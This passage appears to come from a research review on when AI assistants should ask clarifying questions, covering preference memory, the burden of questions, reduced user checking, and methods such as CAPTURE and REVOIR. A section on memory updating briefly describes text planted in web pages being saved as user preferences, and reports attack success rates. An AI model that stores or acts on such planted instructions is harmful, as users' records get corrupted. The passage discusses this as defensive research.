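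Asking about a preference would have had limited benefit for these agents even if the answer were always right, because they might not have acted on it. Calculating a question's value assumes that the assistant picks the best action once it knows the answer. An assistant that hears "direct" and then books a flight with a stopover on the best-reviewed airline has wasted the traveller's time. The main results don't separate changed preferences from stable ones, so they can't show how many failures came from outdated records.

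The difficulty also arises with real conversations. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests memory using 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots, with stored facts that people checked. Even the strongest models reached a ceiling in updating those facts correctly. However, a language model wrote the new conversations that called for an update, so this part of the test was partly artificial.

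### Real changes, passing remarks and planted text

An assistant that updates its records more readily is also easier to mislead. Suppose it has recorded that the traveller prefers cheap flights, and it now reads "only book direct from now on". The traveller may have changed their mind, may mean only the trips their employer pays for, or may be joking. The sentence may also come from an airline's web page that the assistant opened while searching, like the planted instruction that two models saved in Cahyono's experiment.

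*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) presents a system for telling these cases apart. For each new statement, the system can keep the old record, add a new one, restrict the old one to certain situations, replace it, set the statement aside until more evidence arrives, or ask the user. It asks when its uncertainty about which action to take is too high, up to a limit of about one question per twelve interactions.

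It also lowers its confidence in different kinds of record at different rates. Without new evidence, its confidence halves in about 69 days for a lasting preference, about a week for a preference tied to a project, and less than a day and a half for a passing goal. The researchers chose these rates because they worked best on simulated conversations, so the rates aren't estimates of how quickly people's preferences change.

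The researchers compared the system with simpler rules on simulated users.

| Method | Real changes followed | Jokes, slips and weak hints wrongly saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the most recent statement | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Trust only what the user typed | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Trusting the latest statement is the remedy for drift, and here it tracked real changes best but also stored the most noise. On *HorizonBench*, where every change is real, Hossain and colleagues found that this rule did about as well as their own system, CAPTURE, at revising beliefs. But it scored 0.58 at resolving contradictions, compared with 0.72 for CAPTURE, so CAPTURE's extra steps helped even when there were no planted statements. CAPTURE is still far from secure, since planted statements succeeded against the full system 11.5% of the time, and 24.7% of the time when the attacker tailored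 them to it.

Restricting a record to the settings where it applies deserves more attention than the choice between keeping and replacing it. When simulated users wanted different things in different settings, CAPTURE restricted the record 71% of the time, while a system that replaced old records did so 4% of the time. The traveller who accepts a higher price when an employer pays has not changed preferences. An assistant that replaces "cheapest" with "direct" after a business trip will book the wrong ticket for the next holiday, switch back when the traveller complains, and then get the next business trip wrong. Its log would appear to show the traveller's preferences constantly changing.

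Asking a question can separate these cases when no rule about timing or source can, because the answer adds new information. Hossain and colleagues prove that asking beats every method of deciding without asking when κ + ε is less than the error rate the assistant could achieve without asking. Here ε is the probability that the answer is wrong, and κ is the burden of the question as a fraction of the loss from a mistake. If answers are wrong 15% of the time and the burden of a question is a sixteenth of the loss from a mistake, the assistant should ask when it would otherwise be wrong more than about 21% of the time.

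When the researchers removed the system's ability to ask, the share of real changes it followed fell by 3.6 points. The gain from asking is modest partly because the system asked in only about 8% of interactions. By the researchers' labels, 79% of its questions were ones it should have asked. When a traveller says "only book direct from now on", it is more useful to ask "For every trip, or just the ones your employer pays for?" than "Are you sure?"

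## What questions cost people

Most of the flight calculations set the cost of a question at 1, on a scale where the right ticket is worth 10. That number includes the effort of reading the question and working out an answer. If the traveller was busy, it also includes having to stop what they were doing and find their place again. The question may also annoy them or make them reveal something private, and answering it can change how carefully they check what the assistant does next; these burdens are part of the number too.

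### Reading and answering

A well-made question takes only a few seconds to read. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a system that asks about details missing from medical records and limits each question to 20 words and each answer to five. In a set of 12,487 questions, those about drug and test orders averaged 8 words and those about diagnosis codes averaged 15.

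How tiring an agent's questions are seems to depend more on whether they are worth asking than on their length. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) had two professional annotators compare pairs of conversations between an agent and a simulated customer. In the 60 pairs where the agent asked the same number of questions in both conversations, the number of words in the questions predicted which conversation the annotators would find more tiring 57% of the time. A language model's rating of whether the questions were worth asking predicted it 74% of the time. The model rated a question highly if the task needed the answer, the customer could supply it, and the agent couldn't find it in the conversation or look it up. The researchers had chosen conversations of similar overall length, which may partly explain why word count predicted so little. The annotators also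 read the conversations rather than taking part, so they judged how tiring the questions looked.

Some questions are short but hard to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives the example of asking a typical software user about the internal state of the cache manager, which makes the user think and teaches the assistant nothing. Effort also depends on the form of the question, which is partly why *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an agent to choose between open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. A traveller can easily answer "Cheapest or direct?", but few people could answer "How much is an hour of your time worth?" well, even though the answer would help with far more bookings.

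A question can be easy to answer and still intrude on someone's privacy. Suppose the assistant asks whether the traveller has a medical condition that affects where they sit. They can answer in one word, but they may mind doing so more than filling in a long form. Zhang and colleagues' measure doesn't count disclosure as a burden. It would probably even class this question as a light burden, because only the traveller knows the answer. An assistant can often avoid the problem by asking what the traveller wants ("Do you want extra legroom?") without asking why.

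### Interruption and the return to work

Researchers were measuring the effects of interruptions long before assistants asked questions. In 2004, Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey interrupted people at different points in a task and found that interruptions affected their mood more at some points than at others. In 2008, Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke found that people finished interrupted work faster but with more stress and effort, so timing the work alone would have made interruptions look beneficial. *Souffleur* (2026), which reviews this research, adds that people often take many minutes to return to a task after an alert, because the goal they had in mind fades while they attend to something else.

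Programmers may take longer still. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for people fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes for those working on security or a program's overall design. If answering a question took ten minutes from a traveller's work, asking "cheapest or direct?" might still be worthwhile when the fares differ by $120, but asking which seat they prefer wouldn't be.

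The timing of an interruption also matters with AI assistants. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers who used an assistant in their own work for five days. It offered help 229 times, at three kinds of moment. Developers took up 52% of the offers made just after they had saved a finished piece of work. They took up 31% and dismissed 62% of those made just after they had rejected an edit by the AI, and one compared these offers to advertising. The assistant also offered help when a request was ambiguous, which is the closest of the three to asking a clarifying question. Developers took up 46% of those offers, dismissed 23% and ignored the rest. They could ignore an offer without consequences, whereas an agent that needs an answer may stop working until it gets one.

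An agent can also burden people when it isn't asking them anything. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. The participants couldn't predict how long a job would take, and the agent might need their input at any point. Ten often watched the agent work, which felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and some were drawn into it for longer than they intended.

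### Good and poor questions

People will answer many questions if the questions seem to bring them closer to what they want. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looking for a product answered between 11 and 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, though some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 66% and 84% found the system helpful. Between 12% and 17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for, close to the 15% error rate in the flight example.

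Participants in an experiment are probably more patient than someone who just wants a search result. Tavakoli and colleagues note that few people engage with the clarifying questions search engines show them. The people who engage seem to benefit. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) found 16.6% less dissatisfaction in web searches where people used such questions than in the search engine's results overall. But people chose whether to use them, and the paper warns that the comparison isn't fully representative.

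Experiments that vary the quality of the questions are more informative. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that good questions improved both search performance and satisfaction. Poor and even middling questions did harm, so people may be better off with none. For a search on a title shared by a film and a song, *Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Sun and colleagues) gives "Do you refer to the movie or the song?" as a good question and "What song information are you looking for?" as a poor one. Someone looking for the film can't give a useful answer to the second. A good question made up for some of the damage from an earlier poor one, but people gained more, with less effort, when they saw only good questions.

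These results suggest that asking can hurt, so an assistant whose questions are middling on average might do better to ask none until it can tell which ones are good.

### When people stop checking

Good questions can have a drawback that the people answering them don't notice. In the 180-person experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people checked recommendations less after answering clarifying questions. The researchers first ran a small pilot to find out which mistakes people could catch. Each of the 21 participants saw one recommendation that broke a stated requirement, one that misreported a fact from its sources, and one with no mistake. Six people caught the broken requirement and one caught the factual error. Almost nobody would have caught factual errors in the main experiment, with or without questions, so the researchers used only broken requirements.

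The pilot also weakens the case for acting first and waiting for correction. If travellers noticed only six in 21 wrong tickets, asking about the Lisbon flight would be better than acting first whenever the question cost less than 2.4, even if changes were free.

In the main experiment, each person worked through three of six everyday scenarios, such as renting an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Each scenario contained three decisions, each with one stated requirement and one open preference. The New York hotel, for example, had to cost less than $360 including fees, and could be quiet or central. For half of the participants, the assistant asked about two of the three preferences, followed the answers, and chose the third at random. For the other half, it asked nothing and chose all three at random.

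Each participant received one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke a single requirement. Someone who had asked for a quiet hotel might get one on a quiet street that cost $384 including the compulsory fee. Participants could find the mistake by comparing the recommendation with the on-screen list of requirements.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
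| "The assistant understood what mattered to me", out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time spent evaluating it afterwards | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations in which the person named the fault | 38% | 30% |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. The effect was about half a standard deviation for reading time and about a quarter for satisfaction.

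Acceptance rose by about as much for faulty recommendations as for sound ones, so people were more willing to accept either but about as good at telling them apart as before. Some of the increase was justified because the recommendations fitted people's tastes better. Requests to change something as a matter of taste fell from 19% of recommendations to 11%. Whether the increase in acceptance is a problem depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes and how serious they are. If accepting a faulty recommendation does eight times as much harm as needlessly sending back a sound one, then on these figures the increase does more harm than good once more than about 13% of recommendations are faulty.

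The clearest sign that people checked less is that they missed more mistakes in decisions the assistant had asked about. When the broken requirement belonged to one of those decisions, people accepted the recommendation 60% of the time and named the fault 23% of the time. When it belonged to the decision the assistant hadn't asked about, those figures were 43% and 37%, close to the results for people who were asked nothing. Answering questions therefore seems to have made people miss mistakes mainly in the parts of the decision they had just discussed.

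### Why feeling understood may lower scrutiny

Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a clarifying question as they would in conversation. Two people planning a dinner ask each other questions until each thinks the other has understood, then move on. Likewise, a participant who has told the assistant "quiet, please" and sees a quiet hotel may feel that the hotel is settled, even though the two never discussed the fee. The ratings fit this explanation: people who had answered questions felt less need to double-check and thought they had fewer requirements to track, but they didn't report significantly more trust in the assistant. They seem to have concluded that this particular task needed less checking.

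Personalization may explain part of the result, since a paragraph that follows someone's own choice looks carefully considered even if no question came first. People who had already thought about hotels may also have read about them faster. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but researchers could by having the assistant ask questions and ignore the answers, or match people's tastes without asking.

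Participants also weren't spending their own money or signing their own leases, and people might check more carefully when they are. The assistant always asked two questions, each with two options, so the results don't show whether a third question would reduce checking further. The design provides little evidence about factual errors, which people in the pilot rarely caught.

Only 17% of those who answered questions agreed that answering took extra effort, and they rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. A company that measured the cost of questions by surveying its users would have found almost none. The hidden cost is that a question can make the traveller less likely to catch a mistake, and in the flight example this cost is usually small. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assistant books the wrong Friday, which loses 8 if the traveller misses the mistake and 1 if they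 catch it. If a question lowers their chance of catching it from 37% to 23%, that drop adds about 0.1 to the question's cost. For a mistake ten times as serious, the same drop adds about 1.1, which more than doubles the question's cost.

### Prompts that people no longer read

People who see the same kind of prompt many times tend to stop reading it. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 people said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), some users turn on automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. This contributed to 80 of the 290 reports the paper analysed. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files, so even someone who read it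 carefully might have learned little.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for the same change in people who review code written by AI agents. Over time, approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code by Devin, another programming agent. Reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which the paper interprets as a sign of habit, though they might approve more because they have learned that the code is good. Of the reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points, 35% became stricter.

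Repeated approval is weak evidence of what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, says people may approve out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work. An assistant that recorded each approval as a preference would store many that people never deliberately chose.

Kuo and colleagues found no such decline. Developers were as likely to take up the assistant's offers on the fifth day as on the first. But the number of active users fell from 18 to 8, and those who stayed may have been the ones who liked the assistant. They also received only about 13 offers each in the whole study, so people may tolerate occasional interruptions much better than constant ones.

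Most of this evidence concerns requests for approval, where people can easily say "yes" out of habit. Asking a traveller to choose between the cheapest route and a direct one has no such default answer, so habit may matter less, though a tired traveller can still pick whichever option comes first.

If people answer less carefully the more questions they get, each new question makes their other answers less reliable. Suppose a trip involves many separate choices like the one between the two Lisbon tickets. The traveller answers a single question correctly 85% of the time, and each additional question lowers the accuracy of every answer by two percentage points. With six questions, accuracy is 75% and each answer is worth 1.5. At a cost of 1, the sixth question looks worthwhile, but it also lowers the value of each of the other five answers by about 0.14, leaving the traveller about 0.2 worse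 off overall. An assistant that judged each question separately would ask nine, for a total gain of 0.8, compared with 3.2 if it stopped at five.

### Putting a price on a question

The simplest approach is to give every question the same penalty, as Dong and colleagues do, though they acknowledge that modelling people's mental effort accurately is a major open problem. Zhang and colleagues give each question a penalty of 1, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if the agent could have avoided asking it.

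Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a word budget in one of their experiments. Messages within the budget carry no penalty. Beyond it, the penalty rises steadily until, at twice the budget, it equals the value of a perfect answer. With a budget of 100 words, the penalty for a 150-word question is half the value of a perfect answer. Questions of ordinary length carry no penalty, even if they ask about the traveller's health or arrive in the middle of a meeting.

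A third approach is to let the user choose. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, give the assistant the price as part of its instructions. Its score for a conversation is:

R = accuracy − α × questions − β × words

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the penalty per question and β is the penalty per word of the final answer. Someone who is driving can't listen to a long list of possible answers, so they could set β high and accept more questions instead. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats how often an agent should ask for confirmation as a preference that differs between users. Adapting to such preferences raised the average rating of the interaction by 7.6%, although both the users and the judges were language models.

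A setting is useful only if the assistant responds to it. Berant and colleagues trained a small model on conversations with different penalties for asking questions. The model asked a question in 55% of conversations when the penalty, α, was 0, 43% when it was 2, and 18% when it was 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the penalties in its instructions but had no such training, asked more often as the penalty rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, with its share falling from 34% to 22%.

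Researchers assign very different penalties to asking a question. The table gives each penalty as a share of the value of a perfect result, and shows how confident the flight assistant would have to be that the answer is "cheapest" before it stopped asking.

| Where the price comes from | Price of one question | Stop asking at |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, household tasks | 0.05% | 99.9% confidence |
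| Berant and colleagues, lower charge | 2% | 97.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3% to 9% | 96% to 89% |
| The flight example | 10% | 87.5% |
| Berant and colleagues, higher charge | 20% | 75% |

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set a very low penalty for asking questions so that they could compare their system fairly with earlier ones that had no such penalty. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) sets a penalty almost as low, deducting only 1% of a perfect result for the longest conversation it allows. None of these penalties is based on measurements of how much people would give up to avoid a question.

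When the assistant is very unsure, it should ask even at the highest burden in the table. At 60% confidence, a truthful answer about the Lisbon flight is worth 32% of a perfect result, which is more than any burden listed. At 90% confidence the answer is worth 8%, so the assistant should ask if the burden is low and buy the ticket without asking if it is high.

Zhang and colleagues calculate the point at which a person should prefer fewer questions, rather than assuming a single trade-off between burden and task success. They tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users, with and without limits on the number of questions. A limit of three reduced the total burden of the questions by 36% and kept 80% of the improvement from asking. A limit of one reduced the burden by 73% but kept only 49% of the improvement. Questions beyond the third raised task success by about two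 points out of 100 for each unit of burden, so the limit of three benefits only customers who would give up more than about two points to avoid a unit of burden.

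## Whether language models can tell when to ask

To decide whether to ask a question, an assistant must judge how useful the answer would be as well as how much the question would burden the user. Before booking a flight to Lisbon, for example, it has to recognize that the traveller hasn't stated a preference, that the preference would change which ticket it buys, and that the traveller can supply it. Language models have often guessed instead of asking. Researchers have tried to fix this by having models ask whenever they are uncertain enough, training them on questions that led to better results, and having them calculate a question's value before acting.

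### Why models guess

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies. Raters typically read a conversation and compare several possible next replies, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages questions, because raters can judge an answer immediately but don't see what a question would have led to.

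Suppose ten people make the Lisbon request, and six of them want the cheap ticket. They compare two replies, one that books it and one that asks "cheapest or direct?" The six prefer the booking because it gives them what they want. Some of the other four may prefer it too, because the question hasn't got them a ticket. If all ten could answer the question and see what the assistant did next, they would all end up with the right ticket, and as a group they would prefer the question overall.

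*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared how often GPT-3.5 and people check their understanding in conversation. It used 300 real conversations in which one person supported, taught or tried to persuade another. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 was given the conversation up to that point and wrote its own. On average, GPT-3.5 was 77.5% less likely than people to use clarifying questions, follow-up questions or simple acknowledgements such as "I see". It asked no clarifying questions in the support and persuasion conversations, though people rarely asked them there either. People asked the most in the teaching conversations, but even there clarifying questions made up less than 4% of their messages.

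Prompting the model to do better changed how often it asked questions more than it improved its judgment about when to ask them. With this prompting, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages in the support conversations, compared with 28% for people. The timing of its follow-up questions matched people's somewhat better than before, but the timing of its clarifying questions matched no better than chance.

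Shaikh and colleagues also concluded that training on preference ratings makes models check their understanding less, but one of their comparisons supports this only weakly. A Mistral model trained on such ratings asked follow-up questions in 16% of its support messages, compared with 20% for a version without that training. The margins of error overlap, and the trained model gave acknowledgements more often.

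The 77.5% figure describes a 2023 model and is a poor guide to current ones, which differ greatly. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that in planning tasks where the agent had to get missing facts from someone else, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 8.2 questions per task, while GLM-5.3 Flash asked 0.6. Some models still go ahead almost without asking, while for others the problem is now whether they ask the right questions.

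### Asking when the model is uncertain

The simplest remedy is to measure the model's uncertainty and have it ask the user when the uncertainty passes a threshold. But a model can be uncertain for reasons the user can't help with. If someone asks who won the US Open, the model may be uncertain whether they mean the men's or the women's singles, which the user can clarify. It may also be uncertain who won either tournament, and asking the user about that would be pointless.

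*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) introduces Intent-Sim, a method for isolating uncertainty about what the user means. The model writes a clarifying question and then generates ten possible user answers. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the method calculates the entropy of the groups. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. In the paper's illustration, 80% of the simulated answers said awards won, so the entropy is 0.72 bits. For a request to translate "There, on the trunk" into French, 60% of the answers meant part of a car and 40% meant a storage box, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the system could ask only one question, it would ask about the trunk.

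The researchers tested Intent-Sim on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Given one request that clarification would improve and one that it wouldn't, a perfect method would always score the first higher, and random guessing would do so half the time. Intent-Sim did so between 50% and 63% of the time, depending on the task and model, but it still did better than the alternatives in four of six settings. In its best setting, with GPT-3 answering factual questions, clarifying the 30% of requests with the highest scores produced 49% of the improvement available from clarifying all of them. Asking the model whether it needed a follow-up question was less reliable, and in translation it did worse than random guessing.

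These were GPT-3 and Llama 2 models, so newer ones may estimate their uncertainty better. The clarifying questions that the models received answers to were also unusually good, because a separate model wrote them after seeing the possible interpretations.

Better estimates of uncertainty still wouldn't account for how much a mistake matters. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that keeps asking until the model is 90% confident. In their example, naming the right animal in a guessing game earns 1 point, a correct medical diagnosis earns 10, and each question subtracts 0.05. After eight questions about the animal, the model was 55% confident that it was an alpaca. Their method estimated that another question would raise the expected score from guessing by less than 0.05, so the model stopped and guessed correctly. Under the 90% rule, it asked seventeen questions and gave the same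 answer.

In the diagnosis, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, so the threshold rule stopped there, with the wrong answer. Dong and colleagues' method put the value of continuing at 0.70, kept asking, and reached the correct diagnosis, constipation, after 13 questions. The researchers chose these two cases as illustrations, but the problem is general. When they tested different question costs with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two tasks combined, the best of the simpler rules was a 90% threshold at a cost of 0.01 and a 50% threshold at 0.10. At 0.20, not asking at all was best. A designer who relies on a threshold has to find a new one whenever the stakes or the cost of a question changes.

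### Training a model on questions that helped

A model can also learn which questions are useful from simulated conversations. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, published one of the early methods in March 2024. It builds on GATE, the interview method, and works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 reads an everyday request, such as one for a pasta recipe, together with a description of an invented person, and writes an ideal answer for that person.
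2. The model in training sees only the request. It holds ten short conversations with a simulated user who plays the person, asking up to three questions in each.
3. The software calculates how probable the original model would find the ideal answer after reading each conversation. If the person is vegetarian, a question about diet makes a vegetarian recipe more probable, while a question about their favourite plates probably doesn't.
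4. The researchers keep the best of the ten conversations and train the original model on its questions, along with an answer written after reading that conversation.
5. The improved model starts the next round with different requests and people.

After two rounds of training, the model gave answers that GPT-4 rated higher than the original model's on 72% of new tasks. When other models simulated the user, that share fell to 65% with one and at most 62% with another.

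Two versions of the training failed. A model trained only on the questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. A model trained on GPT-4's ideal answers learned to make up details about users, because those answers used facts that hadn't come up in the conversations.

Better questions account for only part of the improvement. When the researchers had the original model write answers from the trained model's conversations, GPT-4 preferred the results at most 57% of the time. The trained model had mainly learned to use what people told it. The researchers chose the length of each conversation at random, so the model learned what to ask but not whether to ask.

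Zhang, Knox and Choi's method, from October 2024, teaches a model both when to ask a clarifying question and what to ask. Each request in their training data has one or more acceptable answers, depending on what the person means. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Simulated users, one for each possible meaning, reply to each question, and the model then gives each user a final answer. A question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted, and the direct answer's score is the share it would have satisfied. Training then makes the model more likely to give replies with higher scores.

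In the Lisbon example, booking the cheap ticket satisfies 60% of travellers and asking satisfies all of them, so asking scores higher. If every traveller wanted the cheap ticket, the two replies would tie. The method breaks ties in favour of answering directly, but it doesn't otherwise penalise asking. If 95% wanted the cheap ticket, asking would still score higher, by 100 to 95, even though in the flight example the question has a value of only 0.4 and a cost of 1.

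The researchers tested three models on questions from Google searches and scored the answers from 0 to 100 on how well they matched what users wanted. They compared their method with a conventional reward model, a program trained on ratings of single replies.

| Model | Before preference training | Rating single replies | Rating what the question led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
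| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

This is more direct evidence that the way people rate replies matters. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, though, because the new method, unlike the reward model, could check the final answers against the correct ones.

All the models in the table asked about every request. The researchers also trained versions that could choose whether to ask, and these did much worse. The Llama 2 version asked about 56% of requests and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the same share of requests was chosen at random. Its choices agreed with people's judgments of which requests were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. Agreement with people is an imperfect target, because asking about an ambiguity doesn't help if the model can't use the reply. A separate model that matched people's judgments 59% of the time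 led to slightly worse final answers.

Asking helped even when a request had only one meaning. Llama 2's score on these requests rose from 25.4 when it answered directly to 38.3 when it asked first. This gain may be an artifact of the simulated user, who knew the right answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but other replies may have given useful hints. A real user who asks a factual question doesn't know the answer and can't give such hints.

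Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the approach to longer conversations in February 2025. For each possible reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for several turns. The reply's reward is the average score of these continuations:

R = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Length includes everything the user has to read and write, and λ sets its weight in the reward. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The reward encourages the model being trained to ask a question that prevents three rounds of corrections, and discourages it from asking one that only makes the conversation longer. Training that accounted for more of the later conversation generally worked better than training on immediate rewards.

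The researchers trained a small Llama model and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. The trained version that did best at mathematics solved 16.5% of the problems, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model, and passed 13% of the programming tests, compared with 11%. The prompted model sometimes asked for clarification it didn't need. The trained version also scored much higher on interactivity, but this is less impressive because the training rewarded interactivity.

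CollabLLM's most useful evidence comes from a study in which 201 real people wrote documents with an assistant. They were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM's model than with conventionally trained ones, and took 10.4% less time. Satisfaction alone could be misleading, since people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment felt better understood after answering questions but checked less carefully. The time saved is a better sign that the questions were worth answering.

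### Calculating a question's value before asking

Training usually fixes how readily a model asks rather than acts, although Berant and colleagues' model could adjust to a stated penalty for asking. Dong and colleagues, like Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, instead have an ordinary model estimate the value of information at each decision. For the Lisbon flight, the model would list the sets of preferences the traveller might have, give each a probability, write several candidate questions and predict how a traveller with each set would answer. Ordinary software would then use these estimates to compare asking with buying a ticket now.

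Dong and colleagues start from a fixed list of possibilities and allow only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, REVOIR, published in September 2026, can handle open-ended requests. The model writes its own descriptions of several possible intentions, scores how well each fits the conversation, and can replace them as it gets more information. REVOIR also simulates how the person would correct a wrong action, so it can take into account the information it would gain by acting first.

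Dong and colleagues tested their method on a flight task much like the running example. The model was given five of a traveller's earlier choices and had to predict which of three new flights the traveller would prefer. The flights differed in eight ways, including price and number of stops. Without asking anything, GPT-4.1 scored 0.17. Asking four questions every time raised its score to 0.36. The new method reached the same score with an average of 1.5 questions. With the best confidence threshold, the model asked an average of 2.8 questions and scored 0.24.

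Across this task, online shopping, and the guessing and diagnosis games, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best threshold or number of questions for each condition after seeing the results. But the count seems to include some narrow losses as matches. When GPT-4.1 shopped online and each question carried a penalty of 0.05, the method scored 0.52 and never asking a question scored 0.54.

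The method lost more clearly when the penalty for each question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the guessing and diagnosis games, it scored 1.38 at a penalty of 0.10 per question, compared with 2.28 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. An accurate calculation shouldn't do worse on average than asking nothing, because the agent can always choose not to ask. The model's estimates of what it would learn, or of how well it would use the answers, must have been too high.

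REVOIR's largest gains came on ADAPT, a set of simulated cooking tasks. For example, the agent might have to make an omelette for a user who wants non-dairy milk and drinks served first but hasn't said so. REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users whose profiles it had seen as examples. A model trained specifically for these tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked.

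The example profiles contributed a lot to this result. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52% of preferences, about the same as always asking, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. In the flight example, the profiles would be data about other travellers, which help the assistant guess what a new traveller might care about.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether REVOIR would adapt when people could correct its answers to ambiguous factual questions. With a small Llama model, REVOIR needed fewer clarifying questions and user corrections in total when corrections were possible, because it often answered first and let the user correct it instead of asking. Every other method needed more. Comparing a question with a correction also favours answering first when mistakes are easy to notice and fix.

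Giving a model more time to reason did not have the same effect. The researchers prompted GPT-5.4-mini to reason before deciding whether to ask or answer, at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it asked for very little clarification, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers suggest that the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer rather than considering whether another question would help. For the Lisbon trip, such a model might compare the two tickets in detail without asking the traveller which they want.

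### How far to trust the calculation

Language models played the users in both sets of experiments. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made REVOIR's internal model of the user different from the simulated user it spoke to, and REVOIR still worked fairly well when that user was inattentive. People checked 89 of the simulated user's decisions to accept or correct an answer and agreed with 72. But someone who answers in half a sentence or changes the subject may be harder to predict than any of these simulated users, and the researchers say testing with real people is an important next step.

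Both methods also look only one question ahead and rely on the model's own probabilities. The losses Dong and colleagues reported at high prices show that errors in these estimates can matter in practice.

Models also disagree about which information is worth having. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, asked 11 openly available models whether the same pieces of information were worth pursuing for a particular purpose. Most pairs of models agreed only weakly to moderately, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.6. One piece of information was the argument that a multi-party system can make it harder to pass policies, which several models scored at 0.97 or more out of 1 for a discussion of whether to oppose collectivism, while three Qwen models scored it at 0. These judgments concern open-ended interviews, which have no single decision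 to improve, so they may vary more than judgments about which ticket to buy. Still, replacing one model with another could change which questions an assistant asks, even for the same user and task.

### Asking about the facts that change the plan

Ask2Decide, a test published by Tang and colleagues in November 2026, consists of 43 planning tasks, such as assigning drivers to routes or nurses to shifts. The agent receives a request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows the missing facts. A solver, a program that finds the best plan under exact rules, then calculates how much each missing fact matters, so the test doesn't rely on a model's opinion.

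A plan has a loss of 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. In between, the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one. To find the worth of a fact, the solver considers an agent that doesn't know whether the fact is true and has to choose one plan anyway. The fact's worth is the loss that even the safest plan risks:

Δ = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

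Suppose the assistant is trying to book the cheapest ticket to Lisbon that meets the traveller's needs, but doesn't know whether the traveller has a meeting they can only get to in time on the direct flight.

| Ticket | No meeting | Meeting | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, $140 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct, $260 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |

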